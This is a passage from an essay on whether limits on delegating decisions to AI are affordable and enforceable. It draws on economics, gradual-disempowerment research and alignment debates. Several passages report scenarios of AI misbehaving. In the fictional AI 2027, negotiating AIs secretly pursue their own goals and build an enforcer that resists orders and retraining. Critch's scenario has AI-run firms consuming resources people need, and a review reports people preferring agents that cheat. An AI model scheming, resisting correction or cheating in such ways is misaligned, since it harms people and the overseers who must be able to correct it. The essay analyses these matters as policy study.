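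Rich societies are also used to paying for slow human work. In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen pointed out that a string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's day, while factories need far less labor per item. Musicians will leave if their pay doesn't keep up with pay in other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it also affects nursing and teaching.

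Cost disease is less serious than its name suggests. Suppose an hour of work produces either one shirt or an hour of nursing, and then better machines raise shirt output to ten an hour. An hour of nursing now costs ten shirts instead of one, but a town that spent 80 hours on shirts and 20 on nursing can keep all its nursing and have 800 shirts instead of 80. Partly for this reason, health care rose from about 5% of US national income in 1960 to about 18% now, while Americans became much richer. Having a judge decide each prison sentence would be another slow service like nursing, expensive compared with everything else but easy to pay for.

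### Richer than before, poorer than a rival

A society can afford a limit on AI in absolute terms if, with the limit in place, it still lives well by the standards of its own past. It can afford the limit in relative terms if keeping it doesn't mean losing something essential to a rival that has no such limit. The 5% limit is easily affordable in absolute terms, but it may not be in relative terms, because the rival is about six times richer.

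This gap is tolerable when the rivalry is mild. France produces roughly a quarter less per person than the United States, partly because the French work fewer hours, and few French voters would give up their August holidays to close the gap. A rich neighbor can even help, since it buys exports and sells cheap goods.

A sixfold gap would cause more trouble, especially over goods in fixed supply. Suppose two countries of equal size each spend 5% of their income on copper, and the world's mines produce a fixed amount. Before AI, each country gets half. Afterwards, the country that limits delegation gets about 14%, less than a third of its earlier share, even though it is 16.8 times richer. It could ban foreigners from buying its farmland, but it has no such power over another country's copper. AI might find new deposits or a substitute, which would reduce the loss. Some of the country's best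 engineers might also move abroad for much higher pay.

If survival is at stake in the rivalry, whether a country can afford restraint depends on how much its rival spends on its armed forces. Suppose both countries produced 100 before AI, and the restrained one now produces 1,680 and its rival 10,000. If each spends 5% of its output on its armed forces, the restrained country spends 84 and its rival 500. Matching the rival would take 30% of the restrained country's output, a heavy but bearable burden, since it would still have nearly twelve times what it produced before AI. But if the rival raises its military spending to 17%, it spends more than the restrained country's entire output. A country with a secure nuclear deterrent doesn't need to match its rival's spending, but most countries don't have one and would need allies.

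Whether a firm can afford restraint usually depends on its costs relative to its competitors', because customers compare its prices with theirs and not with its own prices ten years ago. A law that covers every firm in a country solves this problem among domestic firms, but foreign firms can still undercut them unless the government taxes or excludes imports.

### Growth that depends on delegation

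The gap between the two countries also widens as AI improves, because the 5% limit caps output at 20 times its old level. If AI goes from 100 times human speed to 200 times, output doubles in the country without the limit but rises by only 9% in the country with it. The factory laws did not hold back growth in this way, and cotton mills became more productive after they stopped employing nine-year-olds.

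Growing richer from a practice can make people less willing to restrict it by law. Virginia's legislature debated gradual emancipation in 1832. Cotton then made Southern planters much richer, and by 1860 many of them were ready to leave the Union rather than accept limits on the spread of slavery. In a milder example, nearly all new cars sold in Norway are electric, but the country still pumps the oil that made it rich.

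However, growth may not depend on delegating every kind of decision. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI) and computing power that grows without limit. It defines AGI as the ability to do all economically valuable work with enough computing power. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless that work expands too, or else becomes ever more valuable. His examples include energy, logistics, science, national security and decision making. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed, and he suggests hospitality, literature and judicial work as examples. In his model, the economy eventually automates all the bottlenecks but may leave some supplementary work to people.

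A country with a hundred times the output doesn't need a hundred times as many prison sentences, so reserving sentencing for human judges need not limit its growth. The speed-up formula assumes that every unit of output has to pass through the step reserved for humans, which is roughly true of a bank's loan approvals but not of criminal sentencing. A legislature that wants an affordable limit should therefore ask whether the number of decisions reserved for humans has to rise with output. That number doesn't have to rise for declarations of war or the removal of children from their parents, but it might for commercial lawsuits, since more business probably means more disputes.

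Restrepo offers his lists only as illustrations, and "decision making" covers very different kinds of decisions. Parliament can approve a budget a hundred times larger without voting a hundred times as often, though its members may understand much less of what they approve. The limits that pass this test would still let most of the economy run without people, so people would need a source of income other than work.

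### Wages and labor's share of income

Industrial growth took a long time to raise wages much. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. The early factory acts therefore came before most workers had gained much from growth, but later generations could use their higher wages to keep their children out of the mills.

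Workers' share of income in the United States is unusually low. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income (the total of wages, profits and other income from production) in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Total income was growing fast, at an annual rate of 4.4% after inflation, and profits rose by $206 billion in the quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

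Labor's share has also fallen on another official measure, which covers businesses and counts part of what the self-employed earn as pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* puts it at 52.8%. It ranged from 60% to 65% between the Second World War and early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues took labor's share to be stable at around 60%, but on this measure that has not been true for about twenty years.

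AI probably explains little of the fall in labor's share of income so far. In *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York date the decline to the early 2000s. They found that the drop since the pandemic resembles earlier ones and came almost entirely from changes within industries rather than shifts between them. Researchers have blamed the longer decline on technology, the rise of a few very large firms and higher markups on prices. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, Jared Bernstein (econjared) cites an estimate that about a third of the decline comes from business owners who now take their earnings as profits to pay less tax. Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the record low largely predate the AI boom, as Roytburg reports in *'I don't think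 there's a floor'* (2026). Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far.

Pay can also rise while labor's share of income falls. If total income grows by 4% and pay by 2%, for example, labor's share falls from 50% to about 49%. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, because automation made workers more productive. They expect further automation to raise wages in all twelve industrialized countries they studied. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) similarly finds that AI raises wages while reducing labor's share, as long as it can't replace workers too easily.

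These results describe economies in which people still do much of the work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which machines take over that work. In the model, wages rise early in automation and collapse as the economy approaches full automation. A simplified version shows why. Suppose a country's machines can do ten times as much work as its people, but only on tasks that engineers have automated, and that all tasks matter equally to output. The table sets output and pay per worker at 1 before automation.

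| Share of tasks automated | Output per worker | Pay per worker | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 30% | 3.7 | 2.6 | 70% |
| 50% | 6.3 | 3.2 | 50% |
| 70% | 9.2 | 2.8 | 30% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.1 | 10% |
| All | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Workers gain at first, because machines make everything else plentiful and the tasks that still need people become more valuable. Soon after machines can do half of the tasks, pay falls because too many workers are competing for too few tasks. Once machines can do everything, a worker earns only what the machinery needed to replace them would produce. Doubling the number of machines then raises output from 11 to 21 but leaves pay at 1.

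The wage collapse that Korinek and Suh describe depends on the assumption that human work has a maximum complexity, which machines eventually reach. If there are always harder tasks, and enough of them, wages can keep rising. Restrepo assumes that machines can learn to do everything, yet he expects wages to be higher on average than before AGI. But they stop growing with the economy, because no employer will pay a person more than it would cost to have computers do the same work, and labor's share of income approaches zero. That decline may be very far off. By the figures he cites, all the world's computers perform at most about as many operations a second as 100,000 human brains, although software may need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job.

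Customers may also keep paying for human company or skill for its own sake. When the economics newsletter empiricrafting discussed Restrepo's paper, one of its two hosts gave a 71% chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI, and the other declined to guess. But some workers could lose a lot even if average wages rise. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models three kinds of worker. In the model, pay falls for those who compete with AI, while it grows faster than the economy for those who build AI or work alongside it. The pay gap between these two groups depends only on how productive AI is, not on how many people are in each, so retraining would help those who switch without narrowing the gap.

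The table above also shows why workers might want a limit on delegation. If a law stopped automation at half of all tasks, they would earn 3.2 instead of 1, while the owners of the machines would receive 3.2 for each worker instead of 10. But with full automation, the owners could pay each worker an extra 3 and still keep 7, which would leave both sides with more money than the limit would. Three-quarters of a worker's income would then depend on the owners continuing to pay, or on a government able to tax them continuing to do so.

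### Prosperity without influence

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder of their two outcomes relative disempowerment. In this outcome, people keep their wealth, or even grow richer, through shares, government payments or a basic income, but their role in economic decisions shrinks, and rapid growth hides the change. Eventually almost all economic activity might serve AI operations, such as building ever larger computing facilities, while people live at least as well as they do now.

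If the American economy grew a hundredfold and household spending only tenfold, households' share of spending would fall from about 70% today to about 7%. Everyone would be ten times richer, but a company deciding what to build would have much less reason to care what households want. Consumer boycotts, which can threaten a supermarket today, would have little effect on a firm that sells mainly to data centers.

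People might keep their influence by owning the machines, since shareholders can vote as well as collect dividends. This is probably the best reply to Kulveit and colleagues, and it works best if ownership is widely spread, but small owners have little say. Norway's oil fund holds about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, which brings Norwegians a large income but doesn't let them run the companies. Owners who want high returns also have the same reasons to delegate as everyone else.

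*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for passing a tax on AI use early, before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens. It compares a state that lives on AI revenue to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and asserts that most people in such oil states live in abject poverty. Many Venezuelans do, but most Saudi and Omani citizens live fairly comfortably and cannot vote their rulers out. The Gulf states are therefore a closer match for relative disempowerment than for destitution. They also show that people who live comfortably don't necessarily gain political control, even where the country could easily afford it.

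The same reasoning applies to limits on delegation. A country may be rich enough to keep people in charge, but those who want this may no longer control enough of its wealth, or have enough influence over its government, to make it happen.

### Years in which to correct mistakes

Parliament took 48 years to reach a workable limit on working hours, and many children suffered in the meantime. It had time to correct its failures because the mills and the kind of workers stayed much the same from one Act to the next.

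*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarizes two of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, in which full automation takes 20 years and 5 years. They took those periods from a 2023 forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The 5-year period would end in 2028, which seems early for full automation when people still check most office work. But even 20 years is less than half the time Parliament needed. Legislators are not much quicker now. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its main rules on human oversight will not apply until December 2027.

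Progress could also pause. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technology advances without interruption. A financial crash, a chip shortage or a public backlash might give legislators several more years. A war would also interrupt progress, but governments at war are more likely to suspend limits than to improve them.

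### Restoring human skill and authority

To take decisions back from AI, a country needs people who still know how to make them, whereas restoring limits on working hours after a war only meant sending people home earlier.

Skill can fade quickly. In a 2025 study, 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they performed before their clinics introduced AI. After they began using AI for some patients, they found growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without it. The researchers compared two periods rather than running a trial, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

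The larger loss may come from people who never learn the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, before it can. Barr sees signs that AI is already replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors. If loan officers have 40-year careers and a bank stops hiring them, half will remain after twenty years, each with at least twenty years' experience. The bank will seem well staffed with experts, but if it resumes hiring, it will need twenty years to train new officers to the same level of experience.

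Institutions have recovered lost skills. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching midshipmen to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, because an enemy might jam satellite signals. Restarting was fairly easy because the textbooks still existed, the merchant marine academy had never stopped teaching the subject, and the Navy had kept full authority over its own courses.

Authority may be harder to recover than skill. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that each time an institution bypasses people, it becomes less able to judge or contest the next decision, until voters and officials can't use the formal powers they still have. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a loss of influence is permanent only if people lose every realistic means of restoring it. For example, a parliament that has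 automated its tax office can still order the office to hire people.

Governments have taken back work they had contracted out. Paris ended its contracts with two private water companies at the end of 2009, after about 25 years, and the city's own company took over their work and many of their staff. A city that wanted to take back its water supply from an AI system might find no such staff to hire.

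The obvious precaution is to keep some people in practice, as airlines do by having pilots fly by hand. In the earlier example, a file that took $4,000 worth of human work cost $40 with AI. If the bank had people handle 2% of its files from start to finish, the average file would cost $119, which is about 3% of what the bank paid before AI but about three times what its competitors pay.

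## Whether aligned AI systems could help make limits enforceable

Factory reformers had a handful of inspectors, handwritten registers and petitions, but a government that wanted to limit delegation to AI could use AI to do it. Systems that serve their users well could warn people where a race to delegate was leading, negotiate an agreement to end it and check that everybody complied. This is probably the best reply to those who reject the comparison with labor standards. People who make it concede that AI is harder to regulate than a cotton mill, but argue that regulators will be much better equipped.

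### Advice from an obedient system

The reply dates to a 2021 dispute over *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch. Critch imagined companies that hand their management to AI, trade increasingly with one another, and eventually consume the land, water and oxygen that people need to live. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, objected that these companies' systems were simply failing to do what their owners wanted. Kosoy also thought it plausible that AIs able to serve one person well could work out how to cooperate, since each would gain from becoming a system the others could make deals with.

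Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, asked why an AI chief executive that served its board wouldn't explain to the directors where things were heading. He thought a system that kept them content from day to day while leading them to ruin was a standard case of misalignment.

Critch answered that the directors themselves would tell the system to stop consulting them, because the meetings slowed the company down. The system might warn them, and they would tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would want the others to stop delegating, but none could stop alone without falling behind, and antitrust law might prevent them from agreeing to stop together. A warning helps such a board only if it can act jointly with its rivals, as mill owners could once a law bound them all.

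Christiano also thought that holding on to human values would be only a slight disadvantage in competition. Suppose most of the world invests 99% of its income and one group invests only 95%, spending the rest on people. Christiano estimated that the group's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If growth is proportional to investment, the fall is closer to a third.) The group could tolerate either loss. But it only spends some money it could have invested and still lets AI do all the work at full speed, whereas a rule that reserves 5% of the work for people can prevent most of the possible output.

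In early 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, applied similar reasoning to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He argued that if AI systems do what their users intend, and making them do so costs little, then shareholders, directors and officials will use them to keep their power. They will ask their AIs whether a proposed change would take that power away, and if so they will choose something else. On this view people don't need an agreement with their rivals, because each can protect their own position. Greenblatt still worries that a few people could use AI to seize power from everyone else, and doesn't think the typical person should find the argument reassuring.

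One critic answered with an imaginary contest between two teams. Both ask their AI to make them as powerful as possible, but team B also insists on staying in charge, so team A wins. Greenblatt replied that B's AI could pursue power exactly as A's does and still leave its people the final say over how to use what it gains. Keeping people alive would be cheap, since feeding everyone takes only around 1% of world output. Greenblatt and the critic disagree mainly about whether team B is at a disadvantage only while it makes its AI trustworthy, or for as long as the contest lasts.

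Greenblatt's argument supports doing without most limits on delegation. In team B, AI makes nearly every decision while people keep ownership of the company. That may satisfy someone who owns a large share, but it offers much less to a claims clerk who owns none. Anyone who wants people to keep making decisions also has to argue that AI can help rivals agree to limit delegation.

### AI diplomats

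David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, doubts that further claim but isn't certain. He thinks the answer depends mainly on whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. Things may turn out fine if people would give up little by holding back together, but if they would have to give up a lot, they may knowingly walk into the trap.

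Duvenaud's example is a group of states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might reach a settlement by searching through thousands of possible treaties for one that leaves every state safer, and working out how each state could check on the others. They might also compete in making binding threats. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 10 and could split it evenly. If one first makes an irrevocable commitment to fight unless it gets 8, the other does better to accept 2 than to fight a war that costs each side 20. Each diplomat therefore has a reason to commit first, and if both commit before hearing of the other's threat, the states go to war. A more intelligent diplomat would be better at seeing this danger but would also find the threat sooner. A weaker state's diplomat might also refuse a complicated power-sharing deal in case it eventually left the state powerless.

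Carl Shulman, another participant in the 2021 debate, was more hopeful. He argued that only a few large powers would have to agree, and that they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Honest AI advisers would warn the leaders of these powers that an uncontrolled race could kill them along with everyone else. This argument is persuasive for a catastrophe that threatens the leaders themselves, but less so for a slow loss of influence by ordinary citizens, which some leaders might welcome.

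Duvenaud also compares people's future to that of monkeys in a valuable forest beside a city. Some humans represent the monkeys honestly, but they can't create wealth as fast as humans who work only for themselves, so they become a small, weak constituency. Companies bid for the forest and governments tax it, until even the monkeys with index funds have to sell and then go broke paying rent. The analogy is weak in one respect, because people, unlike the monkeys, start out owning the city and writing its laws.

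Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in the same discussion. An AI that serves people's present wishes will not supply wisdom they lack. A minister who cares mostly about the next election will get excellent help winning it. The AI can mention the long-term danger, but the minister may prefer not to think about it. And if half of the relevant decision-makers let their AIs negotiate a treaty to preserve human oversight while the other half consider it silly, the race continues.

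Developers could build systems that give more weight to what users would want after careful reflection. These systems would probably give better advice, but they would also steer the people who are supposed to be in charge of them.

Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, asked whose AI people would be consulting. Companies and governments deploy most AI systems, and these institutions have an interest in continuing as they are. Kulveit imagined someone asking such a system about gradual disempowerment. In his example, the system politely agrees that the government needs drastic reform, explains that its government overseers won't let it help with that, and offers mental health advice.

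### Games played through artificial delegates

Researchers have tested whether people cooperate better when a program acts for them, though nobody has tested AI diplomats in a real arms race. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, used a game for six players who start with 40 units of money each. In each of ten rounds, a player pays 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps whatever money they have left. If it falls short, they have a 90% chance of all losing that money. The fair share is 20 each, but every player would rather the others paid.

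In some groups, people played for themselves. In a second kind of group, each player chose one of five ready-made agents, and in a third, each player set up their own agent. Players who used agents could not intervene afterwards. A fourth kind of group mixed three people with three agents.

*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version run online, with 460 people in groups of four, a target of 80 and a 50% risk of loss. Each player programmed an agent by filling in a table of how much to pay when the others had paid a given amount. Some groups could pay only 0, 2 or 4 a round, and others any whole number from 0 to 4. After the game, the players learned that there would be a second one and could reprogram their agents.

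| Experiment | Who played | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández Domingos and colleagues | People | 12 | 67% |
| | Ready-made agents | 15 | 87% |
| | Agents that players set up | 8 | 88% |
| | Three people and three agents | 16 | 69% |
| Terrucha and colleagues, first game | People | 44 | 84% |
| | Agents that players programmed | 71 | 59% |

The first experiment seems to favor delegation, but it was small. If agents made no difference, chance alone would give them at least this large a lead over people about one time in six. In the larger experiment, 91% of the groups of people reached the target when there were five possible payments, compared with only about half of the groups of agents. With three possible payments, there was no significant difference.

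The agents had one advantage in the larger experiment. Groups of people who failed the first game tended to pay less in the second, apparently out of resentment, and were more likely to fail again. Players whose agents had failed the first time raised their payments. They seem to have treated the failure as a programming mistake rather than a betrayal, with some reason, since they could see how the others had set up their agents. But the agents missed the target more often because nobody could adjust them during the game, and they left some group members much poorer than others. Most players in the first experiment said they would rather play for themselves next time.

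*Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (2024) models the same game and suggests that a group may do better with badly chosen agents that stick to a plan than with people who make mistakes as they go. If so, agents help because their owners can't interfere, but supporters of limits on delegation want people to be able to.

The games are also a poor model of the race between firms. In the six-player game, a player whose 20 units are needed to reach the target keeps 20 by paying and can expect to keep only 4 by refusing, so paying is in that player's interest once the others can be trusted. In the race between two firms, each firm gains by delegating even if it trusts its rival completely. The games also had a computer that recorded every payment, so players didn't have to verify what others paid. And no player could use a lead to conquer the others. The experiments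 therefore give some reason for hope about states that already want the same agreement and mainly distrust one another, but very little about firms that would profit by breaking one.

Agents can also make people behave worse. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people became more likely to cheat when they delegated, and preferred agents that would cheat without being explicitly told to. People also tend to exploit AI systems they expect to cooperate.

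### Inspectors that can read everything

AI would help most by increasing the number of inspections. The inspectors of 1833 could not visit every mill in a year, but an AI system could read the records of all 500,000 claims refused by the insurer described earlier. It could compare each doctor's notes with the patient's file and flag cases that the doctor seems not to have read.

Suppose the doctors signed 2% of the refusals, or 10,000, without reading them. The system flags 90% of those, but also 5% of the refusals that a doctor did read. That makes 9,000 correct flags and 24,500 false ones, so a regulator couldn't fine anyone based on a flag alone. But if human inspectors investigated 300 flagged refusals, they could expect to find about 80 violations, which would be enough to show a pattern. In a random sample of 300 refusals, they could expect to find 6.

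Records alone can't rule out nominal oversight, but an AI examiner could check more reliably by asking questions, as Horner did with the schoolmaster. It could interview doctors immediately after 1% of their refusals, before they could look anything up. That would mean 5,000 interviews a year at one insurer, far more than human inspectors could manage. The interviews would catch doctors who hadn't opened the file, but not those who had read it carefully and then deferred to the software.

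AI might also make inspection easier to accept. Companies and states resist inspection partly because human inspectors can't forget the trade secrets or military plans they see. An AI inspector could run on a sealed computer inside the company, read everything, report only whether the company had kept the rule, and then delete its memory. Britain and Norway built a prototype instrument that applies a similar idea to nuclear warheads. It measures a closed container and shows only a green or red light, so that inspectors learn nothing about the warhead's design.

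For a sealed AI inspector to work, both sides have to trust it. The inspected side fears that it leaks secrets, and the inspecting side fears that its rival has tampered with it. They could take a simple instrument apart together, but nobody can yet examine a large AI model that thoroughly. The inspector can check only the records it receives, so someone has to establish that those records are complete. Counting chips could help, because it gives a rough estimate of how much AI work the records should cover.

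### Organizing people who have never met

AI could also help people with a common interest find one another. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, envisions AI agents that faithfully represent people and cheaply "mobilise, negotiate, and verify" on their behalf. Seb Krier hopes for something similar in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who pointed out that people can often settle conflicts by bargaining if bargaining costs little. *The Coasean Singularity?* likewise predicts that AI agents will dramatically reduce the costs of searching, negotiating and making deals.

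Suppose an insurer's automated decisions cost 100,000 customers $60 each a year, or $6 million in total. If it costs $100 to find each customer and explain the problem, organizing them costs $10 million. If AI agents can do it for $1 per customer, it costs $100,000. AI agents could also help the translator in Leeds and the paralegal in Ohio find each other, and perhaps even the graduate in Delhi who never learned why nobody was hiring.

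The insurer would have agents too. On the Cosmos Institute's site, a reader of Krier's essay objected that a world of contracts for everything might still favor people with better agents, which means the rich. AI can also help a million former clerks organize a strike, but it can't give them bargaining power over an employer that no longer needs their work.

Duvenaud made the same point about governments in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization. If people come to depend on government payments, Duvenaud expects many to become something like full-time activists, because persuading the government would be their only way to get ahead. AI would make them better activists, but it would also help everyone else competing for the money.

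### A larger temptation

None of this help reduces what a firm gives up by not delegating, and better AI can increase it. In the race between two firms, delegating cost a firm $3 million in lost control. If intent alignment cuts that loss to $1 million, the gain from delegating alone rises from $3 million to $5 million. The firms also have less reason to want a common rule, because if both delegate, each is only $1 million worse off than if neither had. If the loss disappears, only workers, customers and citizens still have a reason to want a common rule.

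AI inspectors could offset some of this. If they raise the share of offenders caught from 50% to 95%, the fine needed to deter a firm falls from just over 6 to about 5.3, even though the gain from cheating has risen from 3 to 5. But detection can't exceed 100%, so improving it from 50% can at most halve the fine needed for a given gain, while the gain itself has no such limit. If faster AI doubles the business at stake to 12, the gain becomes 11 and the fine has to be about 11.6, even with 95% of offenders caught.

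Better verification could matter more between countries, because each would know sooner that a rival had broken an agreement and could respond before falling far behind. Earlier warning wouldn't help a small country that had no effective response. AI could also make countries richer and so better able to pay for restraint, but their rivals would grow richer too.

### Delegating the enforcement

Using AI to enforce a limit on delegation to AI is odd but not contradictory. A law that reserves prison sentences for judges, for example, can allow software to read the courts' records. The difficulty begins when officials can no longer check the software's conclusions, because the AI then decides in practice who has broken the law.

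In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) looks for guidance in American administrative law, which deals with a similar problem. Government agencies know more about their subjects than the legislators who create them and the judges who review them, and they may drift from their original purpose. Congress must therefore give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and be explicit when it delegates a major question. Agencies must consider the evidence, consult the public and give their true reasons. A judge who knows little about air pollution can still check whether an agency did these things.

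Caputo suggests that an AI might research and propose the level of risk at which a new model needs a full safety evaluation, while an accountable person accepts or rejects the proposal. Other matters, such as rules for autonomous AI in the military, might need to be decided largely by people. In the insurer's case, legislators could define a proper review, the AI could flag suspicious refusals and cite the evidence, the company could respond, and an official could decide whether to prosecute. An official who had to rule on all 33,500 flags would soon start signing them without reading them, so enforcement would also need a caseload limit.

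The requirement to give true reasons is the hardest to carry over to AI. A court can demand an agency's internal memos and question its staff, but an AI's explanation may be plausible without describing what produced the flag. Caputo hopes that tools for examining a model's internal workings will eventually let people understand AI decisions better than those of human agencies. The paper is a preliminary sketch and doesn't test any of these safeguards on a working system.

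Limits are harder to enforce when they depend on a treaty between rival states. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025, American and Chinese AIs jointly design a new AI whose first duty is to enforce a treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. The treaty turns out to be a sham, because the AIs that negotiated it were secretly pursuing their own goals. Even a genuine treaty would face a dilemma. If either government could switch off the enforcer, it would be useless against a government that had decided to cheat. If neither could, the arrangement would violate even the weakest kind of limit, the duty to keep a way to stop the AI. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, by contrast, report violations and leave governments to decide what to do about them. This makes enforcement weaker, but people can still correct the inspectors.
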